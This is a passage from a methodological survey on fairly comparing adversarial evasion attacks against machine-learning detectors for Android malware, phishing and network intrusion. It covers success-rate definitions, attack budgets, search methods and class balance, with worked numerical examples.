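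The limit on false positives also allows detectors to have different false positive rates. DeepTrust wrongly flagged 0.98% of the benign apps (about 49) and the DREBIN detector 0.36% (about 18). Lowering the DREBIN detector's threshold until it raised another 31 false alarms might have made it harder to evade. The difference in false positive rates probably explains little of DeepTrust's lead, since SVM-CB had a rate of 0.82% and still detected only 2.3% of the malware in track 1. But an organiser can remove the doubt by setting every detector's threshold to give a false positive rate of exactly 1%.

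### Which samples the attacks start from

The competition reported the share of all malicious apps that each detector still caught. Many papers report the attack success rate instead, and its value depends on which samples count as attacked. Suppose a detector catches $D$ of $N$ malicious samples before the attack. The attack makes it miss $E$ of those and exposes $G$ samples that it had missed before. Then

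$$\text{fall in detection rate} = \frac{E-G}{N}, \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \frac{E}{D}$$

If the attack exposes nothing ($G = 0$), the success rate is the fall in detection rate divided by the original detection rate. A fall of 15 points is a success rate of 15.8% for a detector that started at 0.95, and 27.3% for one that started at 0.55. A paper that reports only the fall therefore cannot be compared directly with one that reports only the success rate. If $G$ is not zero, even the original detection rate is not enough to convert between the two. With 100 samples, a detector that started at 0.55 could lose 20 detections and gain 5, which is still a fall of 15 points but a success rate of 36.4%.

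Counting every miss as a success would give the detector that started at 0.55 an "attack success rate" of 45% before anyone attacked it.

Apruzzese and colleagues assumed an attacker who expects to be detected without an evasion attempt, so they started from pages that their best detector had caught. This works well for comparing attack spaces on one detector, since both attacks start from the same detection rate. To calculate a success rate for one of the weaker detectors, the experimenter should count only the pages that detector caught before the attack.

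If each detector is scored only on the malware it caught, the detectors are tested on different samples. A detector that catches only blatant malware may look robust because blatant malware is hard to disguise. Li and colleagues therefore attacked only malware that all nine of their models detected, and chose this common set separately for each month and each false positive rate.

### What a common set leaves out

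The common set depends largely on the weakest model. One of the nine models detected only 31.3% of unattacked malware on average, so the common set can contain at most about 31% of the malware on average, even though the undefended model detected 70.3%. Li and colleagues call the set conservative because it contains only the most confidently detected samples. These are probably the hardest to push below the threshold, so the success rates are likely to be lower than they would be for all the malware a stronger model detects.

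The sets can also be small. They ranged from 54 samples in September at a false positive rate of 0.5% to 541 in November at 2%. If an attack succeeded on 5 of 54 samples, the success rate would be 9%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 20%.

The sets are at least nested, because a model that catches a sample at a false positive rate of 0.5% also catches it at 2%, where the threshold is lower. Scoring the smallest set at all three operating points would therefore show the effect of the threshold without changing the samples.

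A detector can also be poor even if attacks on the common set rarely succeed against it. The model that detected 31.3% of unattacked malware had been hardened on programs altered by MalGuise. MalGuise had its lowest success rate against this model, 3.2%, compared with 12.9% against the undefended model. If these rates held for everything that each model detects, the hardened model would catch about 30% of the attacked malware and the undefended one about 61%. The true success rate against the undefended model is probably higher than 12.9%, but it would have to reach 57% for the two models to catch the same amount. Li and colleagues also advise against this hardened model, because it detects so little and takes so long to train.

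Three figures are therefore worth reporting: the success rate on the common set, the success rate on each detector's own detected samples, and the detection rate under attack over all the malware. A study that compares attack spaces on a single detector does not need a common set, and both attacks can start from all the malware that the detector catches.

Against the undefended model, the feature-space attack succeeded every time and MalGuise 12.9% of the time, even though the weights, operating points and starting malware were the same for both. Li and colleagues included the feature-space attack partly to compare it directly with MalGuise. But the feature-space attacker had access to the model's gradients, while MalGuise had access only to the model's score, so the 87-point gap reflects differences in both the attack space and the attacker's knowledge.

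The gap also depends heavily on the detector. Their own models first turn each program into an image. As a check, they also ran MalGuise on their common malware set against MalConv, a network that reads a program's raw bytes, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. If one paper had reported the feature-space attack on the image-based model and another had reported MalGuise on MalConv, the two attack spaces would have looked almost equally dangerous.

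## Giving both attackers the same budget

The 87-point gap in the study by Li and colleagues arose partly because one attacker could follow the model's gradients and the other saw only a score. Such access is part of the attack budget, which is hard to hold fixed because "budget" covers at least six quantities, and equalising one can make another unequal.

### Six limits that share a name

| What the limit applies to | Example | What it leaves open |
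|---|---|---|
| Which features may change | Additions only | How many change, and how far |
| How many features may change | At most 100 | Which ones, and how far |
| How far each feature may move | At most 0.1 | How many move |
| What the attacker knows | The features but not the model | How long the attacker searches |
| How much the attacker may search | 1,000 queries | What each query costs |
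| What the attack may cost | A day's work | How the attacker spends it |

In *Rapid degradation of linear Android Malware detection under white-box feature-space perturbations* (Irawan and Atmajaya, 2026), an attacker who knew the whole model could shift every feature at once, each by up to 0.10. This cut the detectors' F1 scores by 68–84%. In the feature-space track of the Android malware competition, an attacker could change at most 100 features but could flip each one completely. The two limits have no common scale. For yes-or-no features, a per-feature limit of 0.10 permits no real change, and a limit of 1 lets the attacker rewrite the entire vector.

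Which features may change can matter far more than how many. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, built an Android malware detector called MalSets, whose malware score cannot fall when an app gains features. If $S$ is the set of features in an app and $o$ is any set of additions, then

$$f(S \cup o) \geq f(S)$$

Five attacks that could only add benign code never evaded it. Against this detector, 10,000 additions achieve no more than one, while removing a single feature might succeed. (The guarantee has a price. A version without it reached an F1 score of 48.1% on unattacked apps, and MalSets reached 38.4%.)

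### One edit, several features

The phishing page from the first section has an address of 52 characters. Suppose its owner wants to move only the length feature and switches to the 22-character address in the worked example by Apruzzese and colleagues. Four of the raw counts change:

| Count | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 52 | 22 | −30 |
| Digits | 13 | 2 | −11 |
| Hyphens | 3 | 0 | −3 |
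| Subdomains | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The owner intended the change $\delta = (-30, 0, 0, 0)$ and got $\delta + \eta = (-30, -11, -3, -2)$, where $\eta$ holds the side effects. Three common measures describe its size differently:

| Measure | Intended change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features changed | 1 | 4 |
| Sum of the changes | 30 | 46 |
| Largest single change | 30 | 30 |

There is no obvious way to give a feature-space attacker the same budget as the page's owner. If the limit is one feature, the owner has exceeded it by changing four. If the limit is four, the feature-space attacker can choose any of the 395,010 combinations of four from the detector's 57 features, while the owner has to accept one particular combination whether it helps or not. If the limit is that no feature may change by more than 30, the feature-space attacker can change all 57.

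The extractor complicates the count further because it already gives this 52-character address the benign score for length. The edit therefore changes other features that the classifier receives, but not the length score it was meant to change. An experimenter has to say whether a limit applies to the edits, the raw values or the numbers that the classifier receives.

### How much each *SpacePhish* attacker changed

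Apruzzese and colleagues equalised some of these quantities. The three attackers they compare have similar knowledge and target similar features, and none sends any queries.

The attacks don't change the same number of features. The website and preprocessing attacks are roughly equal in size, to the extent that the researchers predicted the side effects correctly. The ML-space attack is much larger, overwriting up to 47 features.

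An intruder could also change fewer features, and the experiment doesn't show how much damage that would do. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, earlier attacks by Corona and colleagues eventually evaded an HTML-based phishing detector by changing up to ten features. Many of the 47 changes may therefore be unnecessary, although those attacks targeted a different detector.

Three versions of the ML-space attack would separate the effects:

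1. Copy into the vector exactly the values that the page edit produced. The detection rate should equal that of the website attack.
2. Change only the features that the page edit moved, but set them to any value.
3. Overwrite all 47 features.

The drop from the first version to the second measures what the attacker gains by choosing values freely, and the drop from the second to the third measures the gain from being able to change more features.

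### A limit of 100 changes

Both tracks of the Android competition set the limit at 100. In track 1 the meaning of this limit is clear, because the attack flips yes-or-no features directly. It can add or remove features, but it can't remove those of certain types.

For track 2, Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues also state the limit as 100 features, but the attack they describe selects manipulations of the app, such as adding a permission or renaming one of its screens. DREBIN records the names of an app's screens, so renaming one removes a feature and adds another, which would count as two changes in track 1. A limit stated in features also requires an agreed feature set, but track 2 lets each defender choose their own. A manipulation that changes two DREBIN features may change none of the features another defender uses.

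The attackers also choose from different sets of options. In track 1, the attack starts with features taken from benign apps and can draw on the classifier's whole feature space. In track 2, the attack first tries each candidate manipulation on a copy of the malicious app and discards those that corrupt it or stop it from building. Allowing each attacker 100 choices therefore doesn't give them equal budgets if one has far more options.

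Herzog and colleagues tried to give several attackers the same options. They used 33,280 fragments of code that earlier researchers had cut from benign apps, each with a stored list of the features it adds, including side effects. An attacker may graft up to 100 fragments onto a malicious app. The limit applies to the number of grafts, and each graft may add many features.

Many fragments are useless or redundant against a particular detector. Twelve existing detectors in the study read only the same 10,000 features, chosen during training. MalSets and some related models read every feature in an app. For all but one of the attacks, Herzog and colleagues kept only fragments that add features the target reads, and only one fragment for each distinct change. This left 3,143 fragments against the detectors with fixed features and 7,694 against those that read everything. They also rebuilt an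 existing attack, AdvDroidZero, from the same pool to keep the attackers comparable.

The nominal budget was always 100, but the pool of fragments was 2.4 times as large against some detectors. The larger pool did not make the attacks stronger. Herzog and colleagues tested one neural network design (without the monotone guarantee) both with and without access to every feature. With full access, the success rate of an attack called EvadeDroid fell from 86% to 71%, and that of an informed random attack fell from 64% to 54%. The rates of the other three attacks changed by less than 2 points. The additional evidence of malice probably helped the network more than the additional fragments helped the attackers.

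Limiting every attacker to the same 3,143 fragments would not make their budgets equal, because a fragment that adds three visible features for one detector may add 30 for another. The fairest way to report such a budget is to give the number of grafts, the size of the usable pool and the number of features that changed.

### How hard the attack searches

An attacker who may change 100 features still has to find the right ones to change. A failed attack can mean either that no evasion exists within the limit or that the search missed one. If the search is better in one space than in the other, the difference in search quality will look like a difference between the attack spaces.

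The results from Herzog and colleagues show how large this effect can be. All five of their attacks add code fragments to the same malicious apps, up to the same limit. The table gives their success rates, averaged over 30 months, against DeepDrebin, a neural network that reads the 10,000 fixed features:

| Attack | How it chooses fragments | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blind random | At random from all 33,280 | 49.5 |
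| Informed random | At random from the usable pool | 76.8 |
| AdvDroidZero | With a selection tree, guided by queries | 30.2 |
| EvadeDroid | At random, keeping a fragment only if the score drops | 99.4 |
| White-box | By picking the fragment that lowers the score most | 100.0 |

Some of the spread arises because the attackers know different amounts about the model, and only the white-box attacker can see inside it. But AdvDroidZero and EvadeDroid both learn from queries and use the same usable pool, and they still differ by 69 points. AdvDroidZero did worse than random choice from that pool, though this may be due to how the researchers rebuilt it rather than to the original method. Either way, a study that used one of these two attacks to represent the problem space would conclude that real attackers rarely succeed or that they almost always do, depending on which attack it used.

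Researchers who attack text classifiers ran into this problem early. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, studied attacks that replace words in a text until a classifier mislabels it. If a text has $W$ words and each has $T$ possible substitutes, the number of altered texts is

$$(T+1)^W - 1$$

With 20 words and five substitutes each, that is about 3.7 million billion, so no attack can try them all. Each attack needs a search method and a set of rules that say which substitutes are acceptable. The rules define what Yoo and colleagues call the search space, the set of altered texts that the attack may consider. (It is a different idea from the attack space. All these attacks change the text itself.)

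They found that papers proposing a new search method often also changed the rules for allowed substitutions. One paper compared its attack with an earlier one that used a different language model to filter out bad substitutions. Another claimed a better search method after dropping the rules that preserved the text's meaning. When such an attack succeeds more often, readers can't tell whether it searches better or just has looser rules.

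Their remedy was to hold the rules fixed and change only the search method. They tested each method under three sets of rules, and they corrected two published algorithms that could break the rules when combining candidates. These are some of the success rates against BERT, a language model that they had trained to classify Yelp reviews, with the average number of queries per review in brackets:

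| Search method | Substitutes from word embeddings | Substitutes from HowNet | Substitutes from WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) |
| Greedy | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) |

The greedy method tries every possible substitution, keeps the best and repeats. The particle swarm improves a population of altered texts at once. Comparing results within a column of the table shows the effect of the search method, which is 17 to 24 points here. Comparing results that differ in both search method and substitutes can't separate the two effects. For example, the weakest method with HowNet substitutes beats the strongest method with word-embedding substitutes by 25 points.

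Comparing attack spaces requires holding the search method fixed while the space varies. In the greedy method's row, for example, the success rate ranges from 39.5% to 93.2% depending on the rules alone. But the same method used 810 queries in one case and 3,668 in another, so fixing the algorithm does not equalise effort. A cap on queries would, although the result then depends on the cap chosen. On the Yelp reviews, methods that first rank words by importance did best with few queries, and the greedy method overtook them as the cap rose.

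In malware and phishing research, the search method tends to change with the attack space, because experimenters can follow the gradient on vectors, as Irawan and Atmajaya did, but often have to search real objects by trial and error. Gradient methods also differ in strength. Irawan and Atmajaya found that many small steps consistently beat one large step under the same limit.

The pairing is avoidable. An experimenter can run trial-and-error search on vectors, and the white-box attack in the table above uses the model's internals to choose among real code fragments. The competition used the same kind of genetic algorithm in both tracks. Adding just one extra attack to the usual pair, trial and error in feature space, splits the gap in two:

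$$\underbrace{L(F,\text{gradient}) - L(P,\text{trial})}_{\text{reported gap}} = \underbrace{L(F,\text{gradient}) - L(F,\text{trial})}_{\text{search}} + \underbrace{L(F,\text{trial}) - L(P,\text{trial})}_{\text{space}}$$

Here $L$ is the fall in the detection rate. In an invented example, the gradient attack lowers detection by 80 points, trial and error on vectors by 45, and trial and error on real objects by 30. Of the 50-point gap between the first and last attacks, 35 points come from the gradient attack's search method and extra knowledge, and 15 from the space. This split assumes that trial and error works equally well in both spaces. It may not, because a genetic algorithm that can combine any two sets of feature changes may fail to combine two sets of code changes.

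### Restricting both attacks to the same features

One remedy is to let the feature-space attacker change only the features that real edits can change. *Defending against Adversarial Malware Attacks on ML-based Android Malware Detection Systems* (2025) bases its defence on the observation that changes to real apps can affect only a limited set of features. To find that set, the experimenter makes the real edits, extracts the features again and records which ones changed and in which direction. The feature-space attack may then make only those changes.

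This removes the feature-space attacker's most obvious advantage, but that attacker can still combine changes freely. Length, digits and hyphens may all be on the list, for example, and the attacker can still shorten the address while leaving the hyphens in place. The code fragments in *More Is Never Less* offer a stricter version, because each one adds either all of its features or none. Herzog and colleagues treat a graft as the app's features plus the fragment's stored ones, which captures typical side effects but can miss any that depend on the particular app.

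A stricter match also leaves less to measure, because there is no difference between the attackers when both must deliver the same vectors. A looser match, in which they share a list but can combine its entries freely, does leave a difference. However, that difference measures only how well a feature-space attack stands in for a real one, not what an intruder gains from write access.

The list will also be incomplete if the experimenter overlooks a possible edit. Yuan and colleagues found one page edit that did far more damage than those in the original experiment, so a list based on the original edits could have been too short. Even when their features are matched, the attackers can still differ in what they know and how they search.

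### Plotting detection against the budget

Instead of defending one limit, an experimenter can run both attacks at many limits and plot the detection rate against each. The competition did this for track 1 only. These are the percentages of malware that each detector still caught:

| Detector | Track 1, 25 changes | Track 1, 50 changes | Track 1, 100 changes | Track 2, 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
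| DeepTrust | 43.3 | 33.8 | 19.9 | 77.7 |
| SecSVM | 15.0 | 10.6 | 5.4 | 11.7 |
| SVM-CB | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| C-PCT | 4.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 35.8 |
| DREBIN | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.8 |

A curve allows two readings. At a limit of 100, SecSVM caught 6 points more malware in track 2 than in track 1. Reading sideways instead, the attack on real apps with 100 changes did about as much damage to SecSVM as an attack on vectors with somewhere between 25 and 50. For the other four detectors, 100 changes to real apps did less damage than 25 changes to vectors. The second reading is often more useful, because it does not depend on both tracks counting changes in the same way. It asks how large a feature-space attack would have to be to match the real one. (The attackers in the two tracks also had different knowledge, so the answer here covers both differences.)

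Comparing detectors at a single limit can also mislead readers about which is stronger. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues separately tested wAdvNet, one of the networks inside DeepTrust. It had the same false positive rate as SecSVM and almost the same detection rate on unattacked malware. It caught more malware than SecSVM after 25 changes (17.0% versus 15.0%) but less after 50 (9.6% versus 10.6%). The differences are small, between 13 and 26 apps out of 1,250, but the ranking of two attack spaces could also reverse as the limit changes.

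Every point on a feature-space curve should come with the share of attacked vectors that are still valid, because larger limits make contradictions more likely. For example, if an address has 52 characters and its longest word has 28, an attacker who can reduce the address length by up to $b$ characters can make the address shorter than its longest word when $52 - b < 28$, or $b > 24$. If the attacker can also increase the word length by up to $b$, this contradiction becomes possible when $52 - b < 28 + b$, or $b > 12$.

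Suppose 30 of 100 altered vectors evade the classifier at a small limit, and all 30 are valid. At a larger limit, 90 evade, but only 25 of those are valid. The raw success rate triples, but the share that could correspond to a real object falls from 30% to at most 25%. A search that respected the rules would never do worse with a larger limit, since it could reuse its earlier solutions. A fall in valid evasions therefore shows that the attack is using its budget on impossible inputs. For an ML-space attack, which bypasses the checks, the experimenter should still report validity but not count invalid vectors as failures.

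Validity checks can also differ between spaces. Track 1 enforces validity with rules about which features the attack may remove. Track 2 builds the altered app, which Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues say ensures that it is functional. But an app can build successfully and still crash, or lose the malicious behaviour the attacker needs. To make the two curves comparable, an experimenter also has to run the altered apps.

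Curves don't put the two attacks' budgets in the same units. One step along the horizontal axis may be a flipped feature for one attack and a grafted code fragment for the other. Curves also don't make the two searches equally strong, so a weak search with a large limit can make a detector look robust.

### Matching by cost

Attacks in any space take time and money, so these could serve as a common measure. Researchers often count queries instead, and Yoo and colleagues use the count as a proxy for running time. On Yelp reviews with HowNet substitutes, a method that ranks words by importance succeeded 92.3% of the time with 344 queries on average, while a particle swarm method needed 62,346 queries to reach 96.6%. An attacker who pays for each query would rarely find the extra 4 points worth the money.

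Queries work less well as a shared budget when the attacks are in different spaces. In track 2 of the competition, scoring one candidate requires producing a new app and running the whole detector on it, while in track 1 it requires only scoring an altered vector. The computation needed also depends on the target. Herzog and colleagues estimate that one step of their white-box attack takes about a billion arithmetic operations against DeepDrebin and about a million against MalSets.

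Counting queries is least useful for comparing the twelve *SpacePhish* attacks, since none of them uses any. Apruzzese and colleagues instead rank the attacks by the resources they require. The simpler website attack takes about a dozen lines of simple code and a rough idea of how phishing detectors work. The informed version needs the extractor's exact thresholds, which could take a long investigation or many earlier queries to find. The preprocessing and ML-space attacks require breaking into the detector, and the ML-space attack requires the most resources overall. The researchers give only this order, without hours or prices, and invite others to develop measures of human effort.

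Even with prices, equal spending would be hard to define, because a break-in is expensive once and then almost free, while page edits cost a little each time. If an attack has a fixed cost $a$ and a cost $c$ per page, and lowers the detection rate by $L$, then the cost of each additional page that gets through, over $N$ pages, is

$$\frac{a + cN}{LN}$$

For the random forest on δPhish with all 57 features, the page-editing attack lowered detection by 18 percentage points and the ML-space attack lowered it by 95. In an invented example, an automated page edit takes one second and a break-in takes 200 hours, after which changing vectors takes no time. With 1,000 pages, each additional evasion takes the page's owner about 6 seconds and the intruder about 13 minutes. The intruder spends less time per additional evasion only above roughly 136,000 pages. Halving the break-in time would halve that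 threshold.

The calculation also treats every evasion as equally valuable. A changed phishing page can reach every visitor whose detector it fools, while breaking into one person's device lets phishing pages through only on that device. Matching the attacks by cost therefore requires estimating how many victims each can reach as well as what each costs. Even then, the two attackers have different knowledge and change different numbers of features.

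## Class balance and the mix of samples within each class

Even with equal budgets, two attacks are hard to compare if one experiment used equal numbers of malicious and benign samples and the other used one malicious sample for every 19 benign ones. The ratio in the training set changes the classifier, while the ratio in the test set changes only some of the metrics.

### One attack at two test ratios

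Suppose that a trained detector has a false positive rate of 0.01 and that an attack cuts its true positive rate from 0.95 to 0.80. An experimenter measures this on 1,000 test samples. If 500 are malicious, the detector catches 475 before the attack and 400 after it, with 5 false alarms both times. If only 50 are malicious, it catches 47.5 on average and then 40, with 9.5 false alarms. In per cent, the metrics are:

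| Metric | Half malicious, before | Half malicious, after | 5% malicious, before | 5% malicious, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 95 | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | 97.0 | 89.5 | 97.0 | 89.5 |
| Accuracy | 97.0 | 89.5 | 98.8 | 98.05 |
| Precision | 99.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 80.8 |
| F1 score | 96.9 | 88.4 | 88.8 | 80.4 |

Accuracy, the share of all samples that the detector labels correctly, falls by 7.5 points in the first test and 0.75 in the second, though the attack is equally effective. If $\pi$ is the malicious share of the test set, then

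$$\text{accuracy} = \pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{FPR}), \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

so a 15-point fall in the true positive rate lowers accuracy by only $15\pi$ points. A detector that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 95% in the second test.

Precision is a poor measure of evasion at either ratio, because the attack adds no false alarms. The attack lowers precision by 0.2 points in the first test and 2.5 in the second, while the two tests differ by 16 points before any attack. The F1 score falls by about 8.5 points in both tests, but the falls are similar only because of the numbers chosen here. If 0.1% of the samples were malicious, the F1 score would fall from 16% to 14%.

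For a fixed classifier, researchers can compare true positive rates, false positive rates and attack success rates across test sets with different class ratios, because each metric uses samples from only one class. They can also compare balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of malicious and benign samples that the detector classifies correctly. Accuracy, precision and F1 are comparable only at the same ratio. A paper that reports only accuracy may still be usable if the attack did not change the benign samples, because dividing the fall in accuracy by the malicious share of the test set, $\pi$, then gives the fall in the true positive rate.

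The choice of metric can also change how good a defence looks. *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (2020), a malware study, found that hardened models caught more unattacked malware than an ordinary network. Their accuracy and balanced accuracy were slightly lower, but their F1 was notably lower. The formulas produce this pattern when benign samples far outnumber malicious ones, because a small rise in the false positive rate then adds many false alarms. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024) found that a third of the 30 security papers it reviewed used metrics that did not suit the application, for example because they ignored class imbalance.

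### Training on unequal classes

*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) appears to be the first systematic test of how training balance affects evasion. DUMB stands for dataset sources, model architecture and balance. The paper examines how well attacks computed on the attacker's own model, called a surrogate, transfer to the defender's model.

They chose three image tasks: telling bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, they collected one dataset through Bing and one through Google. They trained three network architectures on each dataset at four balance levels, from 50/50 to 20/80, which gave 72 models. They kept the test sets balanced and attacked only images the model had classified correctly, so that neither the test ratio nor mistakes made before the attack could distort the success rates.

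Alecci and colleagues found that images from the minority class were easier to attack, based on the attack that transferred best and the task of telling men from women. Against models trained at 20/80, attacks on the minority class worked whatever the class balance of the surrogate's training data, and they became harder as the defender's training set approached 50/50. Making a majority image pass for a minority one was extremely difficult. They point out that malicious samples are usually the minority in security datasets, so evasion goes in the easier direction.

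They also conclude that a mismatch between the attacker's and the defender's class balance can severely weaken transfer, though the attacks on 20/80 models show that it doesn't always. Part of any penalty may come from attacking a different model, rather than from the mismatch in balance. They trained only one model for each combination of dataset, architecture and balance, so when all three match, the attacker and the defender have the same model. Training a second model with the same settings but different random starting weights would separate the two effects.

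The result for the minority class has two weaknesses. Alecci and colleagues created imbalance by keeping all 3,500 training images of the majority class and cutting the minority class from 3,500 to as few as 875. The 20/80 models therefore had 4,375 training images and the balanced ones 7,000, so the effect of imbalance cannot be separated from the effect of a smaller training set. The same class was also the minority throughout each task, so a gap between the two classes at 20/80 could come from rarity or from a difference in difficulty. Comparing the same class at several balance levels removes the difference in difficulty, but the size of the training set still varies.

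The follow-up study, *DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025), added adversarial training. It used 13 attacks and 10 training strategies, one of which was ordinary training. This gave 240 target models per task and, by the paper's own calculation, 129,600 evaluations, which it rounds up to "over 130,000".

Marchiori and colleagues do not analyse balance separately, but their results on failures contain some evidence about it. They count a failure when an attack succeeds more often against an adversarially trained model than against the ordinary one, which happened in 20.5% of evaluations. The attacker's and defender's training sets had different balances in 76% of the failures. This is about what we would expect if balance had no effect, because with four balance levels, three-quarters of all model pairs differ in balance.

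Dividing each case's share of the failures by its share of the model pairs gives these approximate failure rates, assuming that every pair produced a usable result:

| What the two models share | Same balance | Different balance |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset source and architecture | 8% | 12% |
| Dataset source only | 27% | 26% |
| Architecture only | 11% | 12% |
| Neither | 24% | 24% |

A difference in balance mattered little except in the first row, where "same balance" again means attacking the surrogate's own configuration. A difference in architecture increased the failure rate by a factor of about two or more. Most failures were minor. About 73% involved attacks that initially succeeded less than a fifth of the time, and even a rise from 2% to 3% would count as a failure. These figures describe when adversarial training backfires, but they don't show whether an imbalanced training set makes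 a hardened model weaker.

### How imbalance weakens the rarer class

Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting*, explain part of the effect with a simple model. In its one-feature version, benign samples have scores centred on $-\eta$ and malicious ones on $+\eta$, both with standard deviation $\sigma$. The training set has $K$ benign samples for every malicious one, and training counts each error on a malicious sample $\rho$ times. The classifier with the fewest weighted errors flags every score above

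$$c = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\eta}\ln\frac{K}{\rho}$$

With equal classes and no extra weight, the cut-off is halfway between the two centres. As benign samples become more common, it moves towards the malicious side, since the classifier makes fewer errors overall by missing some malicious samples. The table gives the detection rates when $\sigma = 1$ and an attack lowers every malicious score by 0.5:

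| Class centres | Benign samples per malicious one | Cut-off | Detected, no attack | Detected, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 84% | 69% |
| −1 and 1 | 10 | 1.15 | 44% | 26% |
| −2 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 98% | 93% |
| −2 and 2 | 10 | 0.58 | 92% | 82% |

In the first two rows, the same attack succeeds 18% of the time against the detector with balanced training and 41% of the time against the other detector. This difference is much smaller when the classes are further apart.

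In this model, class imbalance changes only the cut-off, so the two detectors become identical if the experimenter sets them to the same false positive rate. Matching the rates might also remove some of the effect that Alecci and colleagues measured. It can't remove all of the effect in a real network, because the network also learns less about a class from 875 images than from 3,500.

Adversarial training widens the accuracy gap between common and rare classes. Wang and colleagues kept 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images for each of five classes and only 50 for each of the others. Average accuracy on unattacked images was about twice as high for the common classes as for the rare ones after ordinary training, and 16 times as high after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network classified no images correctly from three of the rare classes.

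When one class is rarer, a robust classifier can miss far more of it than an ordinary classifier does. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* that the robust classifier has less information to separate the classes with. In their example, 4 features distinguish the classes strongly and 48 do so weakly. An attacker can reverse the weak features, so the most robust linear classifier ignores them. If one class is about 7.4 times as common as the other, an ordinary classifier misses fewer than 0.1% of the unattacked samples in the rarer class, while the robust one misses 50%. With equal classes, the robust one would miss only 2.3%. Hu and colleagues prove this for normally distributed data and find that imbalance has a different effect when extreme values are more common.

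Training does little to correct the gap, because it minimises the average error over the training set. For two classes, a formula from Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, reduces to

$$E_{\text{balanced}} - E_{\text{training}} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \pi\right)(E_{\text{mal}} - E_{\text{ben}})$$

where $E$ is the error rate under attack and $\pi$ is now the malicious share of the training set. Suppose that a detector misclassifies 40% of attacked malicious samples and 2% of benign ones. If 5% of the training samples are malicious, the average error is 3.9%, and with equal classes it would be 21%. An attacker has no reason to respect the average, as Zhang and colleagues note, and can send only samples from the weak class.

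### Equal ratios, different mixes

Two datasets with the same ratio of benign to malicious samples can still contain different kinds of each. The two Android datasets from Arp and colleagues both had ten benign apps per malicious one and differed only in the app stores that the malware came from. With one set of features, the true positive rate fell by 12 points, but accuracy fell only from 0.994 to 0.980. The published precision figures imply that the false positive rate roughly doubled, from about 0.3% to 0.6%, because the classifier had learned from different malware.

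Types of network attack can differ even more in how much evasion affects their detection. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) changed the feature vectors of 1.2 million flows from a network of smart devices. Port scans make up 36% of the flows, and some other attack types far less than 1%. The changes lowered the F1 score by up to 78% for reconnaissance, in which an intruder probes a network for weaknesses, but by only 0.04% for password guessing. The same detector would therefore look far weaker on a dataset of mostly reconnaissance than on one of mostly password guessing.

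Rarity alone doesn't explain this difference, because password guessing was rarer than any of the reconnaissance types. Even equally common classes can differ widely. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021), one adversarially trained network learned from the same number of cat and car images in CIFAR-10, but it correctly classified 25.3% of attacked cat images and 71.6% of attacked car images. Its rate across all classes was 52.1%.

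The mix can also change the difference between two attacks. Tian and colleagues compared a standard attack with a stronger one of their own on another hardened network. The stronger attack lowered accuracy by 3.9 points more than the standard attack overall, but by 10.2 points more for deer and 0.9 points more for cars. A test set with more deer would have made the overall difference look larger.

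Differences between attack spaces can depend on the mix for the same reason. Some phishers own their domain, while others put a page on a site that they have broken into and can't change its domain. Suppose that the attacks lower the detection rate by these invented amounts, in points:

| Kind of phishing page | Page edit | Vector edit | Extra damage from vector edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the phisher's own domain | 30 | 35 | 5 |
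| On a site the phisher broke into | 5 | 35 | 30 |

The vector edit does 10 points more damage overall if 80% of a dataset's phishing pages are of the first kind, and 25 points more if 20% are. Both figures could come from fair comparisons. Malware families (groups of malicious programs that share code) could produce the same effect if some families still work after changes that would break others.

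The mix of benign samples affects a detector's false positive rate. A network detector that wrongly flags 0.2% of web browsing and 3% of file backups has a false positive rate of 0.48% if the benign traffic is 90% browsing and 10% backups, and 1.6% if it is half of each. An experimenter who sets the threshold to allow a 1% false positive rate will therefore choose a lower threshold on the first mix than on the second. Two attacks tested at the same false positive rate face equally strict detectors only if the benign samples match too.

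The mix of samples in the training set also changes the classifier. In one case, gradient-boosted trees stopped detecting a modified login attack after being trained on more attack types.

### Resampling, reweighting and separate rates

Resampling changes the training ratio by discarding samples from the common class, which loses information, or by repeating samples from the rare one, which adds none. *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (2020) reports on a competition dataset whose largest class was 17 times the size of its smallest. The F1 score averaged over the classes fell as the researchers repeated more samples from the small classes. Experimenters should use either method only after splitting the data into training and test sets, or copies of one sample may end up in both. Raj and colleagues resampled only their training set for this reason.

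Reweighting keeps every sample and makes errors on the rare class count for more, which is the role of $\rho$ in the formula for the cut-off. Wang and colleagues tested it on versions of CIFAR-10 in which half the classes were rare. These are the percentages of attacked images that the networks classified correctly:

| Training method | 10:1, all classes | 10:1, rare classes | 100:1, all classes | 100:1, rare classes |
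|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 37.0 | 14.2 | 30.4 | 1.6 |
| With reweighting | 41.3 | 42.2 | 25.6 | 10.3 |
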